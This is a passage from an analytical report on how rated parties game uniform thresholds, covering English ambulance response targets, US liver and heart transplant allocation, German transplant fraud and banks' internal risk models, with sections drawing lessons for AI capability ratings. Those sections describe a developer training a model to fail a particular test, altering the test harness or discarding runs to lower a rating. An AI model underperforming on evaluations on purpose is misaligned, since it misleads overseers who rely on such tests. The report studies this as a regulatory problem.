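A government review in 2005 moved the start of the clock to the moment the emergency call reached the ambulance control room, and this became the uniform rule in 2008. The new start was clearer and stricter. If a call-taker needed 90 seconds to establish the details and an ambulance arrived seven minutes later, the response time was seven minutes under the old rule and eight and a half under the new one. Services could no longer shorten their recorded times by deciding that the details had taken a while to establish.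 But Bevan and Hamblin complain that the review did not settle what counted as life-threatening or propose any checks to catch gaming.

The earlier start also meant that every second spent asking questions on the phone counted against the eight minutes. A service could protect its score by sending a vehicle first and finding out what was wrong afterwards. Turner (2017), who led the evaluation of the next reform, lists habits that developed around the targets. Services sent several vehicles to one patient and then stood some down. They also sent fast cars to "stop the clock" while the patient waited much longer for an ambulance that could take them to hospital.

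From 2015, NHS England tested a different approach. Call-takers asked a few quick questions to identify the most urgent cases, and had extra time before they had to send a vehicle to anyone else. *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) compared services that tried this with services that did not. Of 30 indicators, 23 improved and two got worse. The evaluation estimated that the change could free more than 10,000 vehicle dispatches a week nationally, and found no serious harm to patients that it could attribute to the change. Because the comparison services were working under the old rules at the same time, this is good evidence of a real improvement.

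Three services then also tested new categories. The first version put too many calls in one category, so the designers redrew it. In the second version, only category 1 calls needed a response within eight minutes. These made up 6% to 11% of incidents, depending on the service. The existing system set an eight-minute target for at least half of all emergency calls.

This spread is much narrower than in the star-rating years, though it comes from three services rather than the whole country. The services shared a definition of the category but applied it using two different systems for questioning callers, which Turner and colleagues think probably explains the remaining difference.

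The effect of the new categories is harder to judge than that of the extra questioning time. A service that has to rush to a tenth of its calls instead of half will find its target easier to meet even if it performs as before. Turner and colleagues therefore also looked at response times across all emergency callers, and found only a small change across the service as a whole. They had no comparison group for this part of the trial, and say they can't tell whether the new categories are better or worse than the old, "only that it is different".

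NHS England (2017) proposed national adoption all the same, and in July the health secretary authorised it for every ambulance service in England (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 13th July 2017*, 2017). The evaluators had a reasonable case for going ahead on incomplete evidence, because reaching half of all callers within eight minutes had proved impossible. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, the reform set a seven-minute target for the most urgent calls and based it on when the right vehicle arrives, so a service would gain nothing by sending a car just to stop the clock. The reform also set standards for less urgent patients, which *What's next for England's ambulance services* gives as 90% within two hours for category 3 and within three hours for category 4.

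The reform did not settle whether speed is the right thing to measure. In *Written evidence (AES0028)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, Wankhade, Murphy and Heath argue that response times still dominate the assessment of ambulance services, at the expense of quality and patient outcomes.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A developer's capability threshold resembles a state's pass mark, and its test harness resembles the ambulance clock, because changing either can change the rating without changing the model. The two precedents suggest that thresholds will stay far apart while each developer writes its own, and that fixing the threshold but not the harness will leave room for relabelling. They give less support to the fear that every developer will drift towards the laxest threshold. The comparison fails on sample size. England's ten ambulance services deal with between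 1,100 and 4,500 emergencies a day on average, according to University of Sheffield's *How we remodelled ambulance services in England*, so a spike at eight minutes stands out. NCES can match pass rates to NAEP scores because many thousands of pupils take each test. A frontier developer's few models a year are too few to reveal bunching or to match two developers' scales by comparing pass rates. A regulator would have to run the same test on each developer's models and find where each developer's threshold falls on it, which would require access to the models as well as the published ratings.

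## Did uniform urgency definitions stop transplant centres from gaming the waiting list?

Uniform definitions stopped one well-documented form of gaming by American liver transplant centres. Before 2002, a centre could move a patient up the waiting list by admitting them to intensive care. When blood tests replaced intensive care in the definition of urgency, intensive care admissions fell sharply. Heart centres also have uniform definitions, but since 2018 a patient's priority has depended heavily on which treatments they receive, and doctors have given the qualifying treatments to many more people.

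More than 100 American hospitals transplant livers. Each assesses its own patients and reports the results to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the national rules and offers each donor liver to patients in order of priority. In the early 2000s surgeons performed about 6,000 liver transplants a year, and more than 2,000 people a year died waiting. A hospital that overstated a patient's urgency could get that patient a liver ahead of a sicker person at another hospital.

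Transplant centres, like AI developers, have a stake in their own ratings, but centres gain when a rating is too high, whereas developers usually gain when it is too low.

### Priority for patients in intensive care

Under the old rules for allocating livers, patients in intensive care ranked above all other local patients. A clinical score then sorted patients into a few large groups, and waiting time ranked them within each group. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) describes how centres could exploit each of these rules. Centres could list patients years before they needed a liver, to build up waiting time. The clinical score depended partly on doctors' estimates of how much fluid had collected in the abdomen. Many people in the field believed that most centres gave almost everyone a high score for fluid, but no data exist to check this.

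Intensive care gave centres the most direct control, because they decided whom to admit. In Chicago, where several centres competed, the authorities accused the University of Illinois of filling intensive-care beds with patients who did not need them. According to press reports that Snyder cites, some of these patients spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. Medicare, the federal health insurer, eventually fined the university $2 million.

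A federal rule in force from March 2000 required the network to standardise its criteria and to base priority, as far as possible, on objective and measurable medical facts. Intensive-care admission is objective in one sense, since anyone can check whether a patient was admitted. But the hospital decides whom to admit, so admission is only an indirect measure of how ill a patient is.

### The MELD score

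In 2002 the network adopted the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, which estimates a patient's risk of dying without a transplant. The original formula was

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

where ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, and creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, both in milligrams per decilitre. The INR measures how slowly blood clots. Any value below 1 counts as 1, creatinine above 4 counts as 4, and the score stops at 40. The network has since added other inputs, including blood sodium.

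A hypothetical patient has a bilirubin of 6, an INR of 2 and a creatinine of 1.5. The three terms come to 6.8, 7.8 and 3.9, and adding 6.43 gives a score of 25. If her blood tests stay the same, her score doesn't change when she moves into intensive care or waits another year.

Snyder compared the year before the change with the year after, using a national database of liver transplants. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, yet the average recipient was slightly sicker, with a MELD score of 20.0, up from 18.3. Sicker patients should need intensive care more often, so the fall suggests that centres had been admitting many patients to intensive care to move them up the list.

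He then compared areas with different numbers of centres. Of the 50 areas, 23 had only one. Most livers stayed in the area where they were donated, so a centre without local rivals had less to gain from moving its patients up the list.

| | Year before MELD | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
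| Average MELD of those intensive-care recipients, one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average MELD of those intensive-care recipients, several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Intensive-care use fell by almost 13 percentage points where centres competed, compared with about three elsewhere. Before the change, intensive-care patients in competitive areas were noticeably healthier than those in areas with one centre, but afterwards they were about equally sick. The finding on patients' health is less certain, because it is not statistically significant in some of Snyder's stricter comparisons.

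Snyder cautions that he can't show competition caused the gaming, since areas with several centres may differ in other ways. But intensive-care use dropped abruptly in the month when it stopped giving patients priority, which is hard to explain without gaming.

An earlier study, *Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage 'gaming' of the waiting list?* (Scanlon, Hollenbeak and colleagues, 2004), found a similar pattern when it compared areas with more and fewer heart centres. Areas with more competition had more patients in the most urgent category, a relationship that was statistically significant at the 1% level. After a rule change in 1999 made that category less subjective, the relationship was no longer significant. That is weaker evidence of reduced gaming than it sounds, because a relationship can lose significance without getting much smaller. The study also used aggregate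 data, as Snyder notes, so it could not show whether the hearts had gone to the wrong patients.

### Did the gaming change who got a liver?

Snyder expected that if centres had been pushing healthier patients ahead of sicker ones, the average recipient in competitive areas would become sicker once the practice stopped. He found no such change. His estimate rules out an increase of more than 0.66 MELD points per additional centre, which he equates to about 0.3% in expected one-year survival.

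His explanation is that rival centres each moved their sickest patients into intensive care, so their efforts largely cancelled out. But a patient whose hospital admitted people to intensive care only when they needed it could still have dropped behind equally sick patients elsewhere, a loss that an average can hide. Hospitals were also using expensive beds to hold places on the list.

The benefit to patients of switching to MELD is less certain than its effect on gaming. *The MELD System for Liver Allocation* reports more transplants from deceased donors and slightly fewer deaths on the waiting list in the first year. But a scoring formula doesn't produce more donors, and the extra livers alone could account for the fall in deaths.

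### Exceptions to the score

Local judgement is most defensible when MELD underestimates how urgently a patient needs a transplant. Someone with early liver cancer may have nearly normal blood tests, but if the tumour grows too much, a transplant can no longer cure them. A centre can therefore ask for an exception, which gives the patient a higher score than the formula does.

Until 2019, 11 regional boards decided these requests. *United Network for Organ Sharing regional variations in appeal denial rates* examined 6,533 applications from 2005 to 2008 and found large regional differences in how often boards denied appeals and how often patients received transplants. It also cites an earlier study in which boards approved between 28% and 75% of requests, depending on the region. Some regions may have submitted weaker cases, but their patients would have had to differ greatly to produce a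 gap that wide.

Two patients with identical blood tests and tumours could therefore get different scores because they lived in different regions. This doesn't prove that centres were exaggerating. One board may approve three-quarters of requests and another a quarter because they differ in strictness, and the rates don't show whether the applications were honest. But a centre in a lenient region had a way to raise a patient's priority that didn't involve the blood tests.

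In May 2019 the network replaced the regional boards with a National Liver Review Board of three specialist panels. It also tied exception scores to the median score of recent transplant recipients in the surrounding area. Reviewers could still decide that a patient deserved an exception, but they had less freedom to choose how much priority it gave.

UNOS, the non-profit organisation that ran the network for the government, reported in *Two-year monitoring report summarizes National Liver Review Board activity* that approval rates fell for first requests but stayed about the same for extensions of existing exceptions. In *An Early Look at the National Liver Review Board*, Noreen, Hirose and colleagues (2020) found that the median score at transplant had fallen from 29 to 28 for exception patients and stayed at 29 for other patients. They also noted that the approval rate was lower than under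 the regional boards but was slowly rising again.

A computer now approves many requests without a reviewer when the patient meets written criteria for a recognised condition, so the answer is the same in every region. The share approved this way rose from 23% to 51% in the board's first 18 months, according to *18 Month Impact of the National Liver Review Board*. In effect, the network had turned the most common exceptions into rules. A single national board reviews the remaining requests, which removes differences between regional boards, but the national approval rate doesn't show whether two reviewers would make the same decision on the same case.

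The stricter review did not measurably increase deaths on the waiting list, which suggests that patients did not need some of the exceptions that regional boards had granted. However, the network also changed how far livers travel in February 2020, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

### Hearts: priority by treatment

In October 2018 the network replaced its three levels of urgency for adult heart patients with six. It wanted to separate patients in the top levels who had very different risks of death, and to reduce the number of exceptions. Many of the new definitions depended on treatment. A patient could qualify for status 2, the second most urgent level, if doctors had inserted a balloon pump, a device that inflates and deflates inside the aorta to help the heart move blood. Most patients also needed test results showing that the heart was failing to supply the body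 with enough blood.

During consultation in 2016, some commenters warned that centres would use the balloon pump to gain priority because it is easier to insert than other qualifying devices. The network's heart committee found that patients on balloon pumps had death rates comparable to those of other patients due to enter status 2, and kept the pump in that level with stricter conditions. The share of patients on a balloon pump at the time of transplant then rose from 13% to nearly 40%, and the pump accounted for about 45% of all additions to status 2, according to *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, a briefing for the network's board (Carmack, 2023).

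Patients on pumps were also no longer as sick as the committee had expected. By 2022 their death rate while waiting was closer to that of status 3 patients. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since the pump became a worse sign of urgency once it also gave patients priority.

Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, found that practice changed within months of the reform. They assigned patients listed before the reform to the new urgency levels they would have had, then compared them with patients listed in the same months a year later. The share in status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than expected. Use of balloon pumps rose by 4 points and exception requests by 12, while use of low-dose heart-strengthening drugs, which earned less priority, fell by 18.

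### Could there be a medical reason?

Doctors might have used more pumps after 2018 even without the new rule. The pump is relatively cheap, and *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review of the heart reform, notes that doctors can insert it through an artery near the shoulder, so patients can walk and exercise while they wait. If doctors in general had come to favour such devices, hospitals that don't perform transplants should have used more of them too.

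*Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020) tested this with records from 14 hospitals in the United States and Canada, covering patients with worsening heart failure whose hearts were too weak to supply their organs. At seven American transplant centres, the share of patients who received a temporary device rose from 25.4% to 42.6% after the reform. At the other seven hospitals, which were either Canadian or did no transplants, the share barely changed, from 24.5% to 24.1%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study included only 384 admissions, but a general change in medical practice would probably have increased device use at the other hospitals too.

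The rise in device use among transplant recipients also overstates how much doctors changed their behaviour. The reform was meant to get hearts to patients on these devices sooner, so their share of transplants would have grown even if doctors had not used the devices more often. Figures from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data, help to separate the two effects. The share of patients on either a balloon pump or a heart-lung machine roughly doubled among new listings, from 7.9% to 15.6%, and more than tripled among those who received a heart, from 9.6% to 33%. The doubling mostly reflects decisions by centres, while much of the further increase among recipients is an intended effect of the reform.

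None of this shows that a particular doctor inserted a pump for the wrong reason. When either drugs or a pump would be a reasonable treatment, the doctor now knows that choosing the pump may get the patient a heart within days, and an earlier transplant benefits that patient. The doctor can act in good faith and still displace someone sicker. That makes treatment-based gaming hard to police, because an inspector who reads the file will find a reasonable medical decision.

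In December 2023 the heart committee asked the network's board to tighten the definition. Except in emergencies, a centre would first have to show that heart-strengthening drugs had failed. The committee had considered moving the pump down to status 3, but decided this would be unfair to patients for whom it is the best treatment. It applied the same condition to other devices that doctors insert through a blood vessel, so that centres would not switch from one to another.

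The committee estimated that between 65% and 83% of earlier balloon-pump patients would not have met the new condition. The real effect would probably be smaller, because some of those patients may have had the drugs without their centre recording it in the right form, and centres can start giving the drugs first now that the rule requires them. The definition still depends on doctors' treatment decisions, which now include giving the drugs as well as using the pump.

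The committee had reason to worry about switching. Use of the Impella, a miniature pump that doctors thread into the heart, rose from 4.2% of patients at transplant in 2019 to 35.3% in 2024, according to a summary of a study by Potel and colleagues on CTSNet, a website for heart surgeons. About 95% of recipients survived 90 days after surgery in both the earlier and the later years. That survival rate is reassuring about the device, but it doesn't account for patients who waited longer because someone else had an Impella.

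### Upgrades before review

The 2018 reform also failed to reduce exceptions. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) studied the 30,369 adults who joined the heart list between October 2018 and May 2025. Centres requested exceptions for 11,508 of them (38%), and regional boards approved 96.9% of the requests. Approval rates ranged only from 94.5% to 97.9% between regions, so the heart boards were far more consistent than the old liver boards, but mainly because they approved nearly every request.

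Heart patients get the higher status as soon as the centre applies, whereas liver patients have to wait for the board's decision. Heart applications took a median of three days just to reach the regional board, and 3,007 patients had received a heart by then. The boards later rejected the requests for 174 of these patients, including 86 who had received hearts at status 2. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 43 of those 86 would otherwise have been in status 4 and 24 in status 6, the least urgent level.

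For 163 of the 174 transplants, the researchers could see who else was eligible for the heart. They counted 11,374 candidates whom the network would have ranked higher without the exceptions. That count overstates the harm, since 163 hearts could have gone to at most 163 people. It is still a serious failure of the review, because a board can't reverse a transplant.

Ahn and colleagues want boards to decide before the upgrade takes effect, and they point out that only about 1% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant before their application arrived. That figure may understate the risk of waiting, because those patients already had the higher status, and some who received a heart in the first few days might have died during a slower process. Ahn and colleagues do not want to abolish exceptions, which help, for example, patients whose immune systems would reject most donor hearts.

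One proposal is for reviewers to use a newer score, based mainly on five blood measurements, which predicts deaths on the heart waiting list better than the six urgency levels do. This would make the heart system more like the liver system, but not identical, because the score also counts certain mechanical supports.

### False data in Germany

Germany also ranked liver patients by MELD, and in 2012 it emerged that staff at Göttingen University Hospital had reported false data, including that some patients were on dialysis when they were not.

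Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a patient with failing kidneys can have a misleadingly good blood test. To correct for this, MELD assigns the maximum creatinine value of 4 to patients who have had dialysis at least twice in the past week. If a hospital falsely reported dialysis for the invented patient, her score would rise from 25 to 34. The score was otherwise objective, but staff falsified the one input that depended on treatment.

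Auditors then examined all of Germany's liver transplant programmes and in 2013 reported serious violations at four: Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and one in Munich. Germany introduced regular audits, some of them unannounced, and required doctors from several specialties to decide together whether to list a patient. A 2013 law made deliberately misreporting a patient's condition a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The law came too late to apply to the Göttingen case, in which a court acquitted the accused surgeon in 2015. Germany's highest criminal court upheld the acquittal in 2017, partly because no law had specifically made such false reports a crime when he made them.

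MELD did not prevent the German manipulation but made it easier to prove, because an auditor can check a reported dialysis session against the dialysis unit's records. American heart centres could game the list without lying, by inserting a pump in a patient and reporting it accurately.

### What a developer can change

Under the scheme that Caputo and colleagues describe, a developer that rates its own AI model could lower the rating by adding a safeguard. Heron's developer, for example, could install a filter and claim a lower rating even if the filter stopped few attacks. Rating what Heron can do without safeguards would leave less room for this. A separate assessment would test the filter and give the developer credit if it worked.

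But capability scores are easier to game than MELD. A doctor has few ways to worsen a patient's blood test results without endangering the patient, while a developer can train a model to fail a particular test without losing its other abilities. A common capability threshold is therefore unlikely to reduce gaming as sharply as the liver reform did, unless testers can vary the test or keep it secret.

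Both kinds of rating need checking against original records. For Heron, these would include complete run logs and the exact settings of the test harness, so that the developer could not discard an eleventh run and report only ten. An inspector with access to the model could also repeat the test, whereas German auditors could not retest a blood sample from two years earlier.

The timing of review matters most for models with open weights. If a developer can publish the weights while a regulator is still considering the developer's argument for a lower rating, a later refusal will have no more effect than a board's refusal after a heart transplant. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the regulator could review the argument after release, because the developer can still withdraw the model.

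## Did common rules make financial ratings comparable?

Common rules made financial ratings easier to compare, but two banks can still give the same borrower quite different ratings. Large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and those estimates help determine how much capital each bank needs. Banks mostly agree on which of two borrowers is riskier, but not on how risky each one is, and their estimates tend to be lower when a lower estimate would reduce the capital they need.

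Regulators have responded by tightening definitions, inspecting models and limiting how much a bank can gain from its own estimates. For credit-rating agencies, however, American regulators decided against standard terms, while the EU lets each agency keep its own scale and translates the grades into shared bands.

### How a bank's own rating changes its capital

A bank's capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators want banks with riskier loans to have more capital. A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of its loans, each multiplied by a risk weight. Its capital ratio is its capital divided by this total, and the basic international minimum is 8%.

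Under the first international agreement, Basel I, an ordinary loan to a company had a risk weight of 100% whether the company was solid or shaky. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks with approved models estimate the risk themselves. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank would then fail to recover, and the exposure at default (EAD) is how much the borrower would owe at that point. Together they give the loss to expect in an average year:

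expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

If a bank lends a company €10 million with a 1.5% annual probability of default (PD) and a 35% loss given default (LGD), its expected loss is €52,500 a year. Capital is meant to cover losses in bad years, so the Basel formula bases the risk weight on the estimated loss in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) calculates that a three-year loan like this one has a risk weight of about 90%. If the bank estimates the PD at 0.8% instead, the weight drops to 75%. Risk-weighted assets fall from €9 million to €7.5 million, and the capital required at 8% falls by a sixth, from €720,000 to €600,000, although the company is no safer.

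### Thirty-two banks, the same borrowers

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports an exercise in which 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions rated borrowers from a common list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. The borrowers were real, but the loans were mostly hypothetical because the banks had to assume an ordinary unsecured loan. Each bank rated only borrowers to which it was exposed, so the estimates were ones it used to calculate its own capital.

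The banks ranked the borrowers in much the same order, but their estimates differed in level. To see what this meant for capital, the committee assumed that every bank reported a capital ratio of 10%, then replaced each bank's risk weights with the median for the same borrowers. The most optimistic bank's ratio fell to 7.8%. The same fall would occur at a bank with €10 billion of capital if its risk-weighted assets rose from €100 billion to €128 billion. At the other extreme, one bank's ratio rose by at least 1.5 percentage points.

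The ratios of 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one point of 10%. Eight of the others rose by more than a point and two fell by more than a point, so most of the outliers were more cautious than their peers. But the median may be wrong, since all the banks could have been too optimistic.

These figures are rough because the borrowers on the list accounted for less than a tenth of the banks' corporate lending on average, and the committee assumed that each bank treated its other corporate borrowers the same way. It also didn't know how much each bank had lent to each borrower. Across all bank lending, the committee attributes up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights to real differences in what banks hold, which the rules were meant to reflect.

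Banks disagreed most about governments, which rarely default. Relative to the median, the standard deviation of their risk weights was 110% for governments, 43% for banks and about 22% for companies. Part of this gap arises because a small difference between two very low default probabilities is large in percentage terms. Banks also had very little evidence on how much they would lose if a government defaulted. For many governments, the middle half of the estimates of this loss, known as loss given default (LGD), spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. When the committee gave every bank the same LGD for each government, the spread in risk weights fell by about 70%.

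Many banks had chosen one loss given default (LGD) figure for nearly all borrowers of a given type, and the figure varied between banks. Risk weights rise in proportion to LGD, so a bank that assumes it would lose 60% needs twice as much capital as one that assumes 30%. The committee's staff also visited 12 of the banks. Some outliers had used data on medium-sized firms to rate very large ones, and others had used expert judgement to adjust their estimates because they had little data. The committee cautions that an outlier's estimates may still be right.

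### Which banks give lower ratings?

*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large American banks' estimates for syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly. The banks' estimates of the probability of default differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently higher or lower than the others. The disagreement was therefore close to random, which would make ratings noisy but not biased.

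Plosser and Santos followed more banks over time, using quarterly reports from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimate of a loan's probability of default (PD) with the median among banks sharing that loan. On average, one bank's PDs were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

Banks with less capital reported lower risk. If one bank's capital ratio was a percentage point below another's, its estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were about 0.07 percentage points lower on average. Across whole loan portfolios, the PDs of banks with low and high capital could differ by as much as a percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by a third. Optimistic estimates raise a bank's capital ratio, so that effect alone would have given the optimistic banks higher ratios, not lower ones.

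The pattern also appeared within individual banks, whose default probability estimates fell relative to other lenders' as their own capital ratios fell. It therefore probably doesn't just reflect weakly capitalised banks being more relaxed about risk. The link was stronger for privately held companies, where less public information is available to check a low estimate against. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, which suggests that these banks knew things about their borrowers that they left out of the estimates.

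This is good evidence that capital pressure affects ratings, but not that the lower ratings were wrong, because they were compared with other banks' opinions rather than actual defaults. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital.

Some disagreement between lenders is useful. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues find in *Banking on Disagreement* that new loans carry higher interest rates when lenders disagree more about the borrower's risk, even after accounting for other loan characteristics. They link part of this disagreement to lenders' private information. Requiring every bank to adopt the median probability of default would remove the bias, but also any information that only one lender had.

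### When the rating counts

Germany provides a cleaner test, because the same banks estimated PDs for some loans where the estimate affected capital requirements and others where it did not. After Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, large banks moved their loan portfolios to the model-based approach one at a time, as supervisors approved each model. A company that borrowed from two banks could therefore have one PD that counted towards capital requirements and one that didn't.

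Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared banks' estimates of the same company's probability of default in the same year. Estimates used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that were not. For a typical borrower, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

Companies defaulted more often than the banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) implied. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the loans in their model-based portfolios, 76% more than they had to hold. The same banks' estimates were not biased in this way for loans where the PD did not affect capital requirements. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans in their model-based portfolios, so they seem to have known that these loans were riskier than the PDs suggested.

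When an existing loan moved to the model-based approach, its PD did not change significantly, which suggests that staff did not simply lower the PDs already on file. But by 2010, PDs were too low by about a percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Banks may have lent more to companies whose risks their models underestimated. The models would then have become less accurate even if nobody changed them, much as Goodhart's law predicts.

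Behn and colleagues find the most underreporting for borrowers with low PDs, but Plosser and Santos find the strongest effect of capital pressure among riskier borrowers. Both explain their result by the shape of the Basel formula, in which required capital rises quickly at first and then more slowly as the PD increases. Behn and colleagues reason that a small cut in a low PD saves a lot of capital, while Plosser and Santos reason that a high PD needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. If the same curve can explain opposite results, neither result is much evidence of motive, and the comparisons of ratings for the same borrower deserve more weight.

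### Trading losses and a weak penalty

Ratings of trading risk are easier to check than loan ratings because the outcome is known the next day. Banks estimate their value-at-risk, a loss they expect to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day figure at 99% confidence is $10 million, the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or 0.63 days a quarter. Regulators call such a day an exception and count how many each bank has.

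*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions (days when trading losses exceeded the bank's own value-at-risk estimate) a quarter before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. The average over the whole period was 0.54, which makes their models look fine despite the rise during the crisis.

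Markets were unusually volatile in the crisis, so losses could exceed a bank's estimates even if it had reported its risk honestly. The study therefore compared banks within the same quarter and tracked each bank over time. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, an increase of about twice the overall average number of exceptions. If banks estimate their risk correctly, a risky bank should not have more exceptions than a safe one, because it should report a larger value-at-risk.

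A bank normally needs capital equal to three times its ten-day value-at-risk. The multiplier rises if the bank has more than four exceptions in a year, reaching a maximum of four at ten exceptions. Suppose a bank's true value-at-risk is $100 million, so it needs $300 million of capital. If it reports $70 million, it needs only $210 million, or $280 million at the maximum multiplier. The multiplier alone therefore doesn't deter a bank from understating its risk by more than a quarter, although a bank with many exceptions also faces closer supervision and higher compliance costs.

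Begley and colleagues also compared banks just above and just below the line between four and five exceptions. Those just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter. The researchers argue that a bank just below the line is careful to avoid the extra costs of crossing it, while a bank just above has already incurred many of them. A bad model could also produce exceptions quarter after quarter, but the link between low capital and exceptions remained when the researchers accounted for earlier exceptions.

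### A common meaning for default

Two banks' estimates of the probability of default are not comparable if the banks define default differently. Under Basel II, a borrower was normally in default after 90 days of late payment, but national supervisors could extend this to 180 days for household and some public-sector loans. About half of the jurisdictions in the Basel Committee's study did so, and countries also counted the days differently.

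Suppose a borrower misses one monthly payment, then makes every later payment on time but never makes up the missed one. Some supervisors would consider the borrower in default after 90 days, because the account has been behind for that long. Others would not, because the borrower owes only one month's payment.

The EU now has a more detailed common definition of default, which banks have had to apply since the start of 2021. For a loan to a company, the 90-day count towards default starts when the overdue amount exceeds both €500 and 1% of what the company owes the bank. If a company owes €2 million, the count starts once more than €20,000 is overdue. Banks must also treat a borrower as in default if they think it is unlikely to pay in full, which still requires judgement.

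A common definition of default makes banks' estimates of the probability of default more comparable, but it may change required capital less than one would expect. A stricter definition counts more borrowers as being in default, which raises the estimated probability. But some of those borrowers soon resume their payments, so the average loss per default falls, which may offset part of the effect on capital. The definition's effect on European ratings is hard to isolate because banks adopted it while supervisors were also correcting the banks' models.

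### What the inspectors changed

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began a review of their internal models in 2016. According to the ECB (2021), inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 problems for the banks to fix. The corrections added about €275 billion to risk-weighted assets, a 12% increase for the models inspected, and reduced the average bank's main capital ratio by about 0.7 percentage points between 2018 and 2021.

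This is strong evidence that many models had been too optimistic by the regulator's standards. The ECB also says the review reduced differences between banks that did not reflect real risk, but it doesn't say in its announcement by how much. If every bank's risk-weighted assets rose by 12%, the bias would shrink but the proportional differences between banks would stay the same. The ECB could have measured the change in those differences by asking the banks to rate the same list of borrowers before and after the review.

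The review also took five years and needed inspectors who could understand the models. Behn and colleagues note that many banks have more than 100 risk models, with thousands of parameters that need constant recalibration. A regulator that finds a problem in one version of a model may soon have to examine another.

### The 72.5% output floor

In December 2017, international regulators agreed to limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Under this limit, known as the output floor, the risk-weighted assets used to set the requirement must be at least 72.5% of the total calculated with standard risk weights.

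Suppose two banks each have €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under standard weights, but €60 billion and €80 billion respectively under their own models. The floor raises the first bank's total to €72.5 billion and leaves the second's unchanged. At 8%, the first bank's capital requirement rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion.

The floor catches only large understatements. An unrated company normally has a standard weight of 100%, so the bank that cut its loan's weight from 90% to 75% would still be above the floor even if it treated every loan that way. The floor also applies to a bank's total, not to each loan. In the Basel Committee's exercise, most banks' own estimates gave lower weights than the standard ones for companies and other banks, but often higher ones for governments. A bank could therefore use cautious ratings of governments to offset optimistic ratings of companies.

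Adoption has been slow and uneven. The EU's floor started at 50% in 2025, rose to 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, though some concessions will last longer. At 55%, it affects only banks whose models cut their risk-weighted assets by more than 45%, so there is little European evidence yet on what the full floor would do. Britain plans to start in January 2027, and Canada paused its increases at 67.5%. American regulators proposed a version in 2023 and then decided to redraft it, but the largest American banks already must meet minimum capital ratios under standard weights as well as under their own models.

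Floors make capital requirements less sensitive to risk, which removes the reward for underreporting risk but also part of the reward for avoiding it. If the first bank really has unusually safe loans and €60 billion is the right figure, the floor makes it hold capital for risks it hasn't taken. Once the floor applies, the bank can also replace a safe company loan with a riskier one that has the same standard weight without changing its capital requirement.

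Jean-Edouard Colliard, an economist who studied the problem at the ECB, argues that a floor can also give other banks more reason to adopt optimistic risk models. In his theoretical model, banks constrained by the floor lend less, which raises interest rates and makes lending more profitable for the remaining banks. He would instead penalise banks that reported low risk and then suffered unusually large losses.

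Such a penalty would leave honest banks free to use what they know, but it would have to be large. The trading rules already penalise banks whose losses exceed their estimates, and banks short of capital underreported anyway. A penalty would also come too late for a bank that had failed. A floor is cruder but takes effect before the loss, which matters more when a regulator can't easily detect underreporting.

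The 2017 agreement went further for loans to large companies and other banks. Banks may no longer use their own estimates of loss given default (LGD) for these loans and must use fixed values instead. Fixed values are less precise, since losses differ from one borrower to another, but regulators accepted this because these were the loans for which banks had the least evidence.

### Why SEC staff advised against common rating terms

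Credit-rating agencies grade bonds and borrowers on similar-looking scales, usually of letters, but the grades don't always measure the same thing. Some agencies' grades mainly reflect the chance of default, while others also consider how much investors would lose. Suppose two bonds each have a 2% chance of default, but investors would likely recover 80% of their money on the first and 20% on the second. The expected losses are 0.4% and 1.6%. An agency that considers only the chance of default would give both bonds the same grade, while one that considers expected loss would grade the second lower.

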